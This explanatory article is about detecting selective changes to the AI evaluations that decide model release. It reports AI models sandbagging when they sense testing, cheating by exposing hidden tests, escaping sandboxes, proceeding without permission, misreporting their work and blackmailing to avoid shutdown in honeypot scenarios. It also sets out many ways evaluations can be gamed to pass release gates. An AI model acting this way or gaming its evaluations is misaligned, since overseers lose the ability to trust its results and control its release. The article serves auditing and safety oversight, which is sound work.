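# Detecting selective changes to the AI evaluations that decide release

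## How a stable overall score can hide a changed release test

A release evaluation is the set of tests that an AI developer runs on a model before deciding whether to make it available, to whom, and with what restrictions. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of the outcome in a system card, a report released with the model that covers the tests, the results and the release decision. Most of the tests only provide information about the model, but a few can stop a release because the developer's own rules require a delay or restriction after a bad result.

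Anyone whose job is to get the model released (a developer, a contractor, an automated research agent) may gain more from changing one result that blocks release than from raising ten others, and that change can barely affect the overall score. Targeted retuning is a change to the model or the test that shifts a blocking result while the overall score stays about the same. The term covers accidents and honest repairs as well as tricks, which is a large part of why outsiders find it hard to judge.

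### The parts of a release evaluation

The smallest part of an evaluation suite is the item, a single question, task or scenario. A grader (a program, another model or a person) decides whether the model's response to an item passes. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory during the test and limits its time and tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Items of one kind make up a component, which has its own score, and the components make up the suite. The component scores are often combined into one aggregate score, usually a weighted average. A component is a gate if the rules allow its result to block, delay or restrict the release.

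A percentage from such a suite depends on many small decisions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) combined eight public safety tests, ranging from 200 to 1,318 items, and ran them on up to 192 language models. In two tests, the grader only searches the answer for set strings of text; the other six use trained models of various kinds as judges. The harness capped every answer at 1,024 tokens and collected one answer per item. In five of the tests, a model passes by refusing, but in OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, it passes by answering a harmless request that looks harmful.

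The harness alone can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated office tasks in which the model has opportunities to do damage, such as buying something without permission or leaking data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, produced misaligned outcomes at an overall rate of 18.8%. When its instructions included a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the overall rate fell to 8.0%, and the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. A reader comparing two such rates therefore has to know which instructions each model had.

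Scores also leave out how a model reached its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests models) and elsewhere, used only items that the models under study had answered correctly, so that the scores were all alike. A language model then compared the transcripts in pairs, and its comparisons predicted ability on harder items with about a fifth of the error of predictions from the scores alone. Averaging several component scores into an overall score can only lose more information.

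### Gates that need a high score and gates that need a low one

To pass a release test of safe behaviour, a model must score high enough, for example by reliably refusing harmful requests or staying within its authority. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as developing cyberattacks or helping with a biological weapon, require a low enough score instead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the High capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model that reaches a threshold can therefore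 still be released, but later and with more safeguards.

An auditor should be suspicious of a score that is too good at a behaviour gate or too poor at a capability gate. A low score passes a capability gate, so a model can get through by hiding its ability (sandbagging) or because its testers put little effort into drawing out its full ability (elicitation). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, accordingly lists full elicitation among the commitments that developers share.

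Contamination, the presence of a test's own items or answers in a model's training data, also has opposite effects at the two kinds of gate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI suspected contamination, it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Contamination on ExploitBench would have made Astra look more dangerous than it was, which is an error on the side of caution, but in a test of refusals it would have helped the model pass.

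A falling capability score deserves at least as much attention as a rising one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that in the system card for OpenAI's next flagship release, from November 2026, scores on the biological tests for the High threshold had fallen slightly. The outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found some gains and some losses. thezvi's best guess is that the model recognized it was being tested and held back. OpenAI classed the model as High for biological and chemical capability anyway, but if the model had been just above the threshold, the lower scores would have favored release.

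Real release gates do not always have a clear pass mark. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal. Neither condition corresponds to a single percentage. OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert-led assessments, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows for evidence from sources such as literature reviews, market analyses and incident investigations. This flexibility is defensible, since a fixed pass mark on a flawed test offers little protection, but it makes audits harder because the judgement can change even if the tests stay the same.

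### Release decisions of 2026 that turned on one component

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a capability gate affecting a release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, having assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It then kept a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs paused until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI made the Critical designation final on 1 September, after delaying parts of the model's development and release. At first, it restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists a blocking evaluation of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer and users intend) before the company's own staff could use the model. Astra did better than its predecessor on most of the published behaviour tests, but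 this did not change the cyber finding.

A few weeks later, OpenAI held back a model because of its behaviour. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan after internal tests, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained why in a statement included in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The model had improved on "model laziness", its tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult, but it fell short on staying within scope and authorisation and on telling the user accurately what work it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes went ahead with a project without asking for permission.

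Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up. An average is most misleading here, because a rise in the score for persistence can hide a fall in the score for staying within authority. None of the three press accounts gives the scores, so an outsider cannot tell how far the model fell below the required standard, or what that standard was. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back, and described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to use by staff to public release.

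Anthropic's most recent decision went the other way. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, one underlying model with stricter safeguards in the Fable version. The company has two numbered thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 and CB-2, and it concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. The numbers had risen all the same. In the passages that thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from the system card, graders estimated that experts without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams produced with it, against 8.4 working days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with the finding but complains that nobody outside can tell what higher number would have triggered the threshold. (On a separate threshold, for autonomy, thezvi thinks Anthropic got it wrong.)

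A model's headline score can give a very different picture from its release tests, as with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. The system card, as quoted by thezvi, says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often omitted known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company tightened access to its more permissive configurations.

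### What the average does to a gate

Let the suite have n components with scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. The aggregate is

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and, as long as the weights stay fixed, its change between two rounds of testing is

ΔA = w₁Δs₁ + w₂Δs₂ + … + wₙΔsₙ.

The overall score changes by the sum of each component's change multiplied by its weight. It stays the same whenever the weighted gain on the release test equals the total weighted loss on the other components.

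The table gives invented figures for a hypothetical suite of five components, each with 400 items and a weight of 0.2. The gate is the component on unauthorised actions, where the model needs a score of at least 95%. "Injected instructions" are commands that an outsider has planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

| Component (invented figures) | Old score | New score | Change in passes | Effect on aggregate |
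|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 92 | 91 | −4 | −0.2 |
| Answering benign requests | 90 | 88 | −8 | −0.4 |
| Truthfulness | 84 | 83 | −4 | −0.2 |
| Resisting injected instructions | 88 | 87 | −4 | −0.2 |
| Avoiding unauthorised actions (gate, needs 95) | 91 | 96 | +20 | +1.0 |
| **Aggregate** | **89.0** | **89.0** | **0** | **0.0** |

The old and new models each passed 1,780 of the 2,000 items. But the new model passed 20 fewer items across four components and 20 more in the gate, which changed the result from blocking the release to permitting it. Someone who sees only the aggregate score sees 89.0 both times and has no reason to investigate.

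The aggregate can hide a changed gate even when no other score falls. If the other four scores had stayed the same and the gate had risen from 91 to 95, the aggregate would have risen by 0.8 points, which most readers would take for ordinary progress. In a suite of twenty equally weighted components, the same change would add only 0.2 points. Each added test reduces the gate's effect on the average, so a larger suite can make the aggregate a worse guide to the release decision.

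Real components can also move in opposite directions for legitimate reasons. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of their eight tests, a single common factor explained only 47% of the variance between models. They settled on three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context), which explained 77%. Ability on two of the tests of harmful requests correlated with ability on the over-refusal test at between −0.67 and −0.77, meaning that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer who makes a model more cautious can therefore expect one score to rise and another to fall without any tampering.

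That mechanism only partly fits the invented suite. Greater caution would explain why the gate score rose and why the model answers fewer benign requests. But it should also produce more refusals of harmful requests, and that score fell by one point. The drop is four items out of 400 and may be noise, which a significance calculation could test, so the mismatch is at most a reason to look further.

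In one published case the opposite happened, and one category got worse while the total improved. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol and with GPT-6 Astra, and had a monitor flag misbehaviour. Flags of the two lower severities fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, and serious flags fell from 73 to 34. But flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent. If a developer had made credential searching a gate, the total would have improved while the result on that gate got worse. OpenAI disclosed the rise, and readers can find it because the card breaks the flags down by category.

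### Four explanations for the same pass

A sudden change in a gate's score does not show what caused it. Anthropic's figures for unauthorised behaviour are a real counterpart to the invented gate. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That may well be a large improvement, but the percentages alone don't show how much of the drop would carry over to real use. The article also reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent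 Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

For the invented gate, with its 20 extra passes, the checks have to separate four explanations:

1. **The model improved.** It now stays within its authority more often, on these 400 items and on others like them. The pass means what it appears to mean. Tests that a developer writes after training is over give some support to a claim of this kind. OpenAI did this with a test of whether a model tries to get round a refusal from an automatic reviewer: GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did.
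2. **The developer properly corrected the test.** The old version had faults, perhaps a grader that failed acceptable answers, and the new version measures the same thing better. The 96 can then be a fair score, but the 91 is no longer a fair baseline, and the old model might have passed too. Corrections are routine. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because of a misconfiguration, and noted on the same day that it had updated some of its alignment tests. It also warned that scores in older system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, since policies, graders and datasets change.
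3. **Somebody made the test easier.** The items, the grader, the harness or the pass rule became more lenient without becoming more accurate. The new model may behave exactly like the old one, and the 96 is no ground for release.
4. **Somebody fitted the model to the test.** The test is as hard as before, but training or selection has taught the model these items, or their style, and the good behaviour does not extend to situations that look different. The score is accurate for the 400 items and misleading about everything else.

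These can occur together, and even a small share of the gain can decide whether a model passes the gate. The new model passed 384 items and needed 380. Suppose, again as an invented case, that a change to the grader accounts for six of the passes. The model would have passed 378 items under the old grader, or 94.5%, and failed the gate. Most of the 20-item gain would still come from changes in the model, but the release would have depended on the grader. Establishing that the model "mostly" improved is therefore not enough. With a margin of four items, an auditor has to know whether five or more of the passes came from something other than the model's improvement, and then whether the change that produced them was a proper correction.

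A change in the gate score alone can be innocent, because a gate is meant to make a developer who fails it go back and fix that fault. When OpenAI saw that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) less well than before, it adjusted the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests and disclosed the change in the system card. This was selective work on a safety result, done openly and for a good reason. Suspicion should depend on whether the gain holds up when somebody else writes the test items, and on whether the developer can produce the old test and a record of what changed.

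Knowing which of the four explanations is right doesn't establish whether anyone meant to skew the result. A contractor can loosen a grader by mistake. An engineer can fit a model to a test by reusing a convenient file of examples. A team can make only proper corrections and still tilt the result, if it looked for faults only in the test blocking the release and stopped once the model passed. A model could also make the change itself. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra includes, among the dangers of a model capable of AI research, the possibility that it alters evaluation code or results in work that may look ordinary. An agent told to get a failing test to pass might loosen the grader without any person having decided on it, and the pass would be just as invalid.

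## Ways the test itself can be changed

The grader is one of eight parts of a test that someone can change without changing the model. The table lists each part, the reason people usually give for changing it, and the trace the change leaves. The cases in this section are not accusations. Most of the reasons behind them are good, and outsiders know the size of the effects largely because the people running the tests published them.

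| Part | What moves | Usual legitimate reason | Trace for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items kept | Which items count towards the score | An item is ambiguous, broken or leaked | A smaller total; item numbers missing from the new results |
| Grading | The answer key, the grader's instructions, the form of the answer | The old grader failed acceptable answers | Stored responses whose marks differ between versions |
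| Harness and token budget | Tools, memory, limits on length and time | The test should match how people use the model | Configuration files; jumps in tokens, cost or running time |
| Elicitation effort | Prompt design, extra training, expert time | Deadlines, or better methods | Prompt drafts; hours of staff and computer time per component |
| Number of attempts | Tries per item, or runs of the whole test | One try is too noisy | Extra stored responses; gaps in the run numbers |
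| Weights | The share of each component or category | Some failures matter more than others | A total that the old weights do not reproduce |
| Pass threshold | The score a model needs | A new view of how much error is tolerable | The date of the change against the date of the results |
| Valid runs | Which runs count | A crash, a timeout, cheating by the model | Runs started minus runs scored |

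### Items and grading

Deleting items is the simplest change. In the invented suite, the old model passed 364 of the 400 items in the gate on unauthorised actions, or 91%. If somebody deletes 17 of the 36 items it failed, it passes 364 of 383, or 95.04%, and clears the gate with no change in its behaviour. The aggregate rises by 0.8 points. Each deletion may have a decent reason, so the reviewer should look at them together. If the 17 items had been chosen without regard to the model's answers, only one or two would normally be failures.

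A fixed rule for excluding items can also change scores, even when no one chooses the items individually. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules Australian doctors work under, such as which medicines the state subsidises. He excluded any question that no model could answer because he assumed it was unclear rather than hard. When he added fifteen models in September, at least one of them answered some of the excluded questions, so those questions returned to the test and counted against the older models. The older models' scores moved by up to about 1.4 points, though two questions that he repaired at the same time account for part of this. He also publishes the number of scored questions for every model and explains each shortfall. For example, nine models were short by one question because he had reclassified it between runs.

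Changes to grading are harder to judge, because one edit can both correct a test and make it easier. Epstein's scorer required an exact match, so it marked "the entire limb" wrong where the key had "entire_limb". On 7 September he gave nine questions of this kind a fixed list of answers to choose from and ran every model on them again. Before the change, there were 107 cases of a model getting one of the nine wrong both with and without the relevant rule in front of it. Afterwards there were 16, and every model's overall score without the rule rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. But a program that ignored capitals, punctuation and leading articles could mark only 25 of the 107 as correct. Most of the others were paraphrases that a person would have to judge, and picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. Epstein says he cannot tell from his data how much of the change came from fixing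 the grading and how much from making the questions easier.

Correcting an answer key need not favour any particular model. Epstein had taken the answer to a question on acute rheumatic fever from a 2017 review, which a 2020 guideline had replaced. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and lost the mark, while eight gave the outdated answer and gained it. The correction moved every model by 0.7 points, some up and some down, and he could apply it without rerunning the models because he had kept their replies. Corrections that all go in one direction warrant closer scrutiny. In the invented gate, 16 corrected marks in the old model's favour would raise the number of passes from 364 to 380 and turn a failure into a pass.

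### Harness, budget and elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two launch-day scores for the model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

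The adapter affected the score more than reasoning effort did. In the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none. The maximum-effort run was also the cheapest of the six in the Standard harness, at about $26,000. A cap on spending and a cap on reasoning can therefore favour different runs, so a reviewer needs to see both limits.

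A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that only a minimal interface shared by all developers allows a like-for-like comparison, and it now reports both results under separate labels.

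Both are right, but about different uses of the test. Ranking developers requires the common harness, while a gate on dangerous capability requires whichever harness draws out the most capability, since a determined user will build that one. At such a gate, quietly returning to the plainer harness would have lowered Astra's score by 37 points without changing any test item or how it was marked.

Results can be misused even when they are openly labelled. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

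Skipped elicitation work leaves few records. In the public log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several answers) or chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing first). The company judged the risk of seriously underestimating the models' capabilities to be low and began tracking such gaps. To avoid rushed elicitation, it also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, which improves the tests but leaves longer periods without testing.

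If a developer puts too little effort into prompting a model on a capability test that decides release, a reviewer can't ask to see the better prompts that were never written. The best evidence is uneven effort, such as a dozen prompt drafts for most components of the evaluation and only one for the deciding test. When release depends on how the model behaves, the concern is instead that someone kept rewriting the instructions until it behaved well.

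### Attempts and weights

Suppose the old model has a 91% chance of passing each gate item on any one try, and that tries are independent. If an item counts as passed when at least one of two tries passes, the expected score is 1 − 0.09², or 99.2%. If both tries must pass, it is 0.91², or 82.8%. Assuming independence exaggerates this spread, since a model that fails the same 9% of items every time scores 91% under either rule. The rule for combining tries should match the danger. There is reason to require every try to pass in a behaviour gate, because a single unauthorised payment does harm. A capability gate should count a success on any try, since an attacker can try again.

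Published capability figures often come from tests that allow several tries. The blogger Willison notes that Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, was a score "within four attempts". That score is not directly comparable to a single-try result.

Repeating the whole test gives a model another chance to pass by luck. An invented model with a true pass rate of 94% would be just below the gate. If chance decides each of the 400 items independently, the model has a little under one chance in four of reaching 380 passes in a single run, and nearly three in four of doing so at least once in five runs. Real runs can vary less than this. When Epstein ran one model twice with identical settings, asking each of the 142 questions once with the relevant rule and once without it, the outcomes agreed in 276 of 284 cases. The same rate of disagreement would still affect about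 11 items out of 400, more than the four by which the new model in the invented suite cleared its gate.

Changing the weights can directly change the score of a gate that is itself an average. If a gate stands alone, weights affect only how much of its movement shows in the aggregate. Suppose the 400 invented items consist of 300 routine actions, of which the old model handled 97% properly, and 100 serious ones, of which it handled 73% properly. If every item counts equally, the model scores 91%. Raising the weight of the routine items from 75% to 92% brings the score to 95.1% with the same answers.

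A more honest reweighting usually gives more weight to the serious items. A total score may reveal little about performance on them. In Epstein's results, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7% over all questions and 93.6% when the five subject areas counted equally, but only 79.2% on the rules for subsidised medicines. If the category scores are public, anyone can recompute the total under both sets of weights in a few minutes.

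### Pass thresholds and valid runs

A moved pass mark is easy to find when records are dated. Epstein wrote a plan dated 10 July 2026, before he had run any model, to test whether the leading model cleared 90%. On 7 September, after he had the results, he raised the mark to 95%. He explained that an error rate of one in ten is too high for a rule that decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine, and he describes the new figure as his own judgement.

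A stricter mark can also be a form of gaming. Epstein points out that a verdict of "models fail" would have kept his project going, and that the higher mark made this verdict easier to reach. A reviewer therefore has to ask who gains from each result before being reassured by a stricter mark. In this case the higher mark did not affect the outcome. The leading model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible true scores) from 87.1% to 96.0%. Epstein's rule gives a verdict only if the whole interval lies on one side of the mark, and this interval contains both 90% and 95%, so neither mark would have produced a verdict.

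The form of the rule can matter as much as the number in it. In the invented suite, the new model passed 384 of 400 items, or 96%, and the same kind of interval around that score runs from 93.6% to 97.5%. With a threshold of 95%, the model would pass a gate based only on the score but get no verdict under Epstein's rule, because the interval includes 95%.

The widest swing on record here comes from deciding which runs are valid. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it packed code into an interim submission to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR worked out the result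 in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so this choice is not as neutral as it sounds. Counting the runs as failures is defensible and is METR's usual practice, but at a capability gate it most favours release, because a task the model might have solved honestly is recorded as one it could not solve. METR called none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR also believes that prompts and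 the exact wording of tasks affect how much a model cheats, so a change to the harness can alter the number of disputed runs before anyone decides how to count them.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

Less dramatic exclusions deserve the same scrutiny. Epstein's score excludes replies that his software cannot read. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. He dropped another model after 67 of its 284 replies came back empty, because the remainder would have been a biased sample. In the invented gate, voiding 17 failed runs changes a model's score in the same way as deleting 17 items. The difference that matters to a reviewer is that deleting an item removes it for both models, whereas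 somebody can void runs for only one of them.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

A score can change even when every item is sound, every answer is marked correctly and the harness stays fixed. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves this for audits of recommender systems, the software that chooses what a platform shows its users. An auditor scores each piece of content for harmfulness, and the platform chooses how often to show each version of it.

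Sort the versions into classes, so that all versions in a class mean the same thing and do the same harm. Let m(v) be the harm score that a detector gives to version v, between 0 and 1, and let x(v) be the share of recommendations that go to it. The audit metric is the average

M(x) = Σ x(v) m(v).

A metric is safe from this kind of manipulation if it depends only on how much exposure each class receives. Suppose one class contains two versions, v₁ and v₂, with m(v₁) > m(v₂). A platform that shows only v₁ scores m(v₁), and one that shows only v₂ scores m(v₂). Both platforms give all their exposure to the same class, so they cause the same harm but get different scores. The metric therefore fails the condition.

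A single such pair is enough to defeat the audit. In an artificial catalogue that Burnat and Davidson built, one harmful item scores 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 in a disguised form. The permitted average is 0.15, so the platform passes the audit even though every recommendation it makes is harmful.

The repair gives every version the highest score found in its class, which cuts the harmful share in that example to 1.2%. It also guarantees that the harmful share is at most the repaired metric divided by α, provided every harmful class contains a version scoring at least α. In the catalogue α is 0.85, so a permitted average of 0.20 limits the harmful share to 23.5%. The guarantee assumes that the auditor has sorted the versions into classes correctly, and it does not cover new versions outside the published list. A chain of small rewordings can also change the original meaning considerably.

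Their argument is not about release gates, but it also applies when the person choosing the wording of the items wants the model to pass. If the old model fails 16 scenarios as first written but handles them in a second wording, swapping the wordings raises its passes from 364 to 380. Some evidence suggests that models are this sensitive to wording. When Epstein reworded 15 of his questions, ten models gave consistent answers between 67% and 93% of the time, though he cautions that his main software cannot reproduce those figures. The fix is to count a scenario as passed only if the model handles every listed wording. This makes the test harder, so it needs its own baseline, and it leaves open who decides that two wordings are equivalent.

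### Changing what a result triggers

A developer can also keep the score and the pass mark the same but change what happens as a result of them, which can leave a gate unable to stop a release. Anthropic publicly did something close to this in February 2026. Such a change is not targeted retuning in the strict sense, because neither the model nor the test changes.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The second version, from October 2024, dropped the requirement to use tests specified in advance, on the grounds that fixed tests can miss new risks or overstate old ones. Instead, Anthropic would argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

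Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to follow the recommendations on its own. It still promises delay in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens next. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and an oversight body called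 the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable state attackers, by itself. Anthropic also says it could have defined the higher safeguards so that compliance was easy, but rejected this because it went against the policy's intent.

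Anthropic had already complained about ambiguity two weeks before the rewrite, while the old rules still applied, saying that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. But ambiguity alone does not justify giving up a promise to pause. Anthropic had itself responded to unclear results by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The case for giving up the promise depends mostly on the argument about competitors. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

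Critics mostly accept that Anthropic was open about changing its policy, but regret the changes themselves. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still prefers that Anthropic break its commitments openly rather than silently, and especially rather than through a quiet edit just before a release. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports what Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, told TIME after reading an early draft of the policy. He took the change as a sign that Anthropic sees a need for "triage mode", because methods of assessing risk are falling behind capabilities.

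Anthropic then revised the rule four more times. Its log lists three new versions by the end of May, each with a marked-up comparison, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a fourth on 8 July. Version 3.1 specified that the threshold for automated AI research means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though doubling the rate of progress is probably the higher bar if progress also depends on computing power. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Findings on such weapons from before 26 May therefore use a different definition from later ones, and anyone comparing models across that date has to account for the change.

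## Ways the model can be fitted to a release test

A developer can change a test's result without changing its items, grading rules or thresholds. They can train the model on material that resembles the test, or build many candidate models and release the one with the best score. Neither method requires putting the test's own items in the training data, which would be contamination, so searching the data for copied items will not detect either one.

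Both practices are also a normal part of building a model, and nobody expects developers to release their second-best candidate.

### Training on material that resembles the test

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which in 2025 published a set of fictional scenarios in which a model working as an office assistant can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. It later added scenarios that tempt the model to sabotage a rival AI's research or to frame a user for a crime. Testers call such scenarios honeypots because they give the model a chance to misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train the misbehaviour away.

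They first trained against the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the test's structure, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour across the three honeypot tests fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed an assistant resisting nearly the same temptation.

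Training on better answers to the same kind of scenario reduced the rate much more, to about 3%, and adding more transcripts of this kind reduced it to about 1%. To produce these answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instructions before training, so the new model learned to reason about its values unprompted. Dataset size doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%, because the results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

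| Training material for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines the bait | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant also reasons about its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

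The advice dataset looks quite different from the test. The user has the dilemma, and the model has no tools and only gives advice in a chat. This dataset matched the best test-like one with 1/28 as much text. Its quality depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree with its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

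An auditor who finds test-like transcripts in the training data has not yet shown that they produced the pass, since the first batch barely moved the score. The auditor also can't tell from the gate result which kind of training a developer used, because two very different datasets both led to about 1%.

The two datasets produced different results on a broader test, Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which an AI auditor puts the model through many simulated situations. The training scenarios were not built to resemble this assessment. Kutasov and colleagues write that training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, also reports no improvement there.

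The published chart behind this claim compares Claude Sonnet 4 with the experimental models on an older version of the assessment, and its caption says only that the model trained on advice did best in the overall category of misaligned behaviour. The evidence supports a large gain on the honeypots with no matching gain elsewhere, but it doesn't show that test-like training made the model worse or that the advice dataset would lead by the same margin on the current assessment.

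Kutasov and colleagues call test-like training risky because it weakens a developer's ability to detect misalignment while leaving most of the misalignment in place. This is a particular problem for a release test, because after the training, honeypots mostly measure how well the model learned to handle honeypots rather than how it behaves under temptation in general.

They consider it sensible to train directly on the cases that matter when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object here because they think the honeypot results are a sign of a much broader failure, and that training on the test would improve those results without fixing the failure itself.

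### The models that Anthropic trained this way

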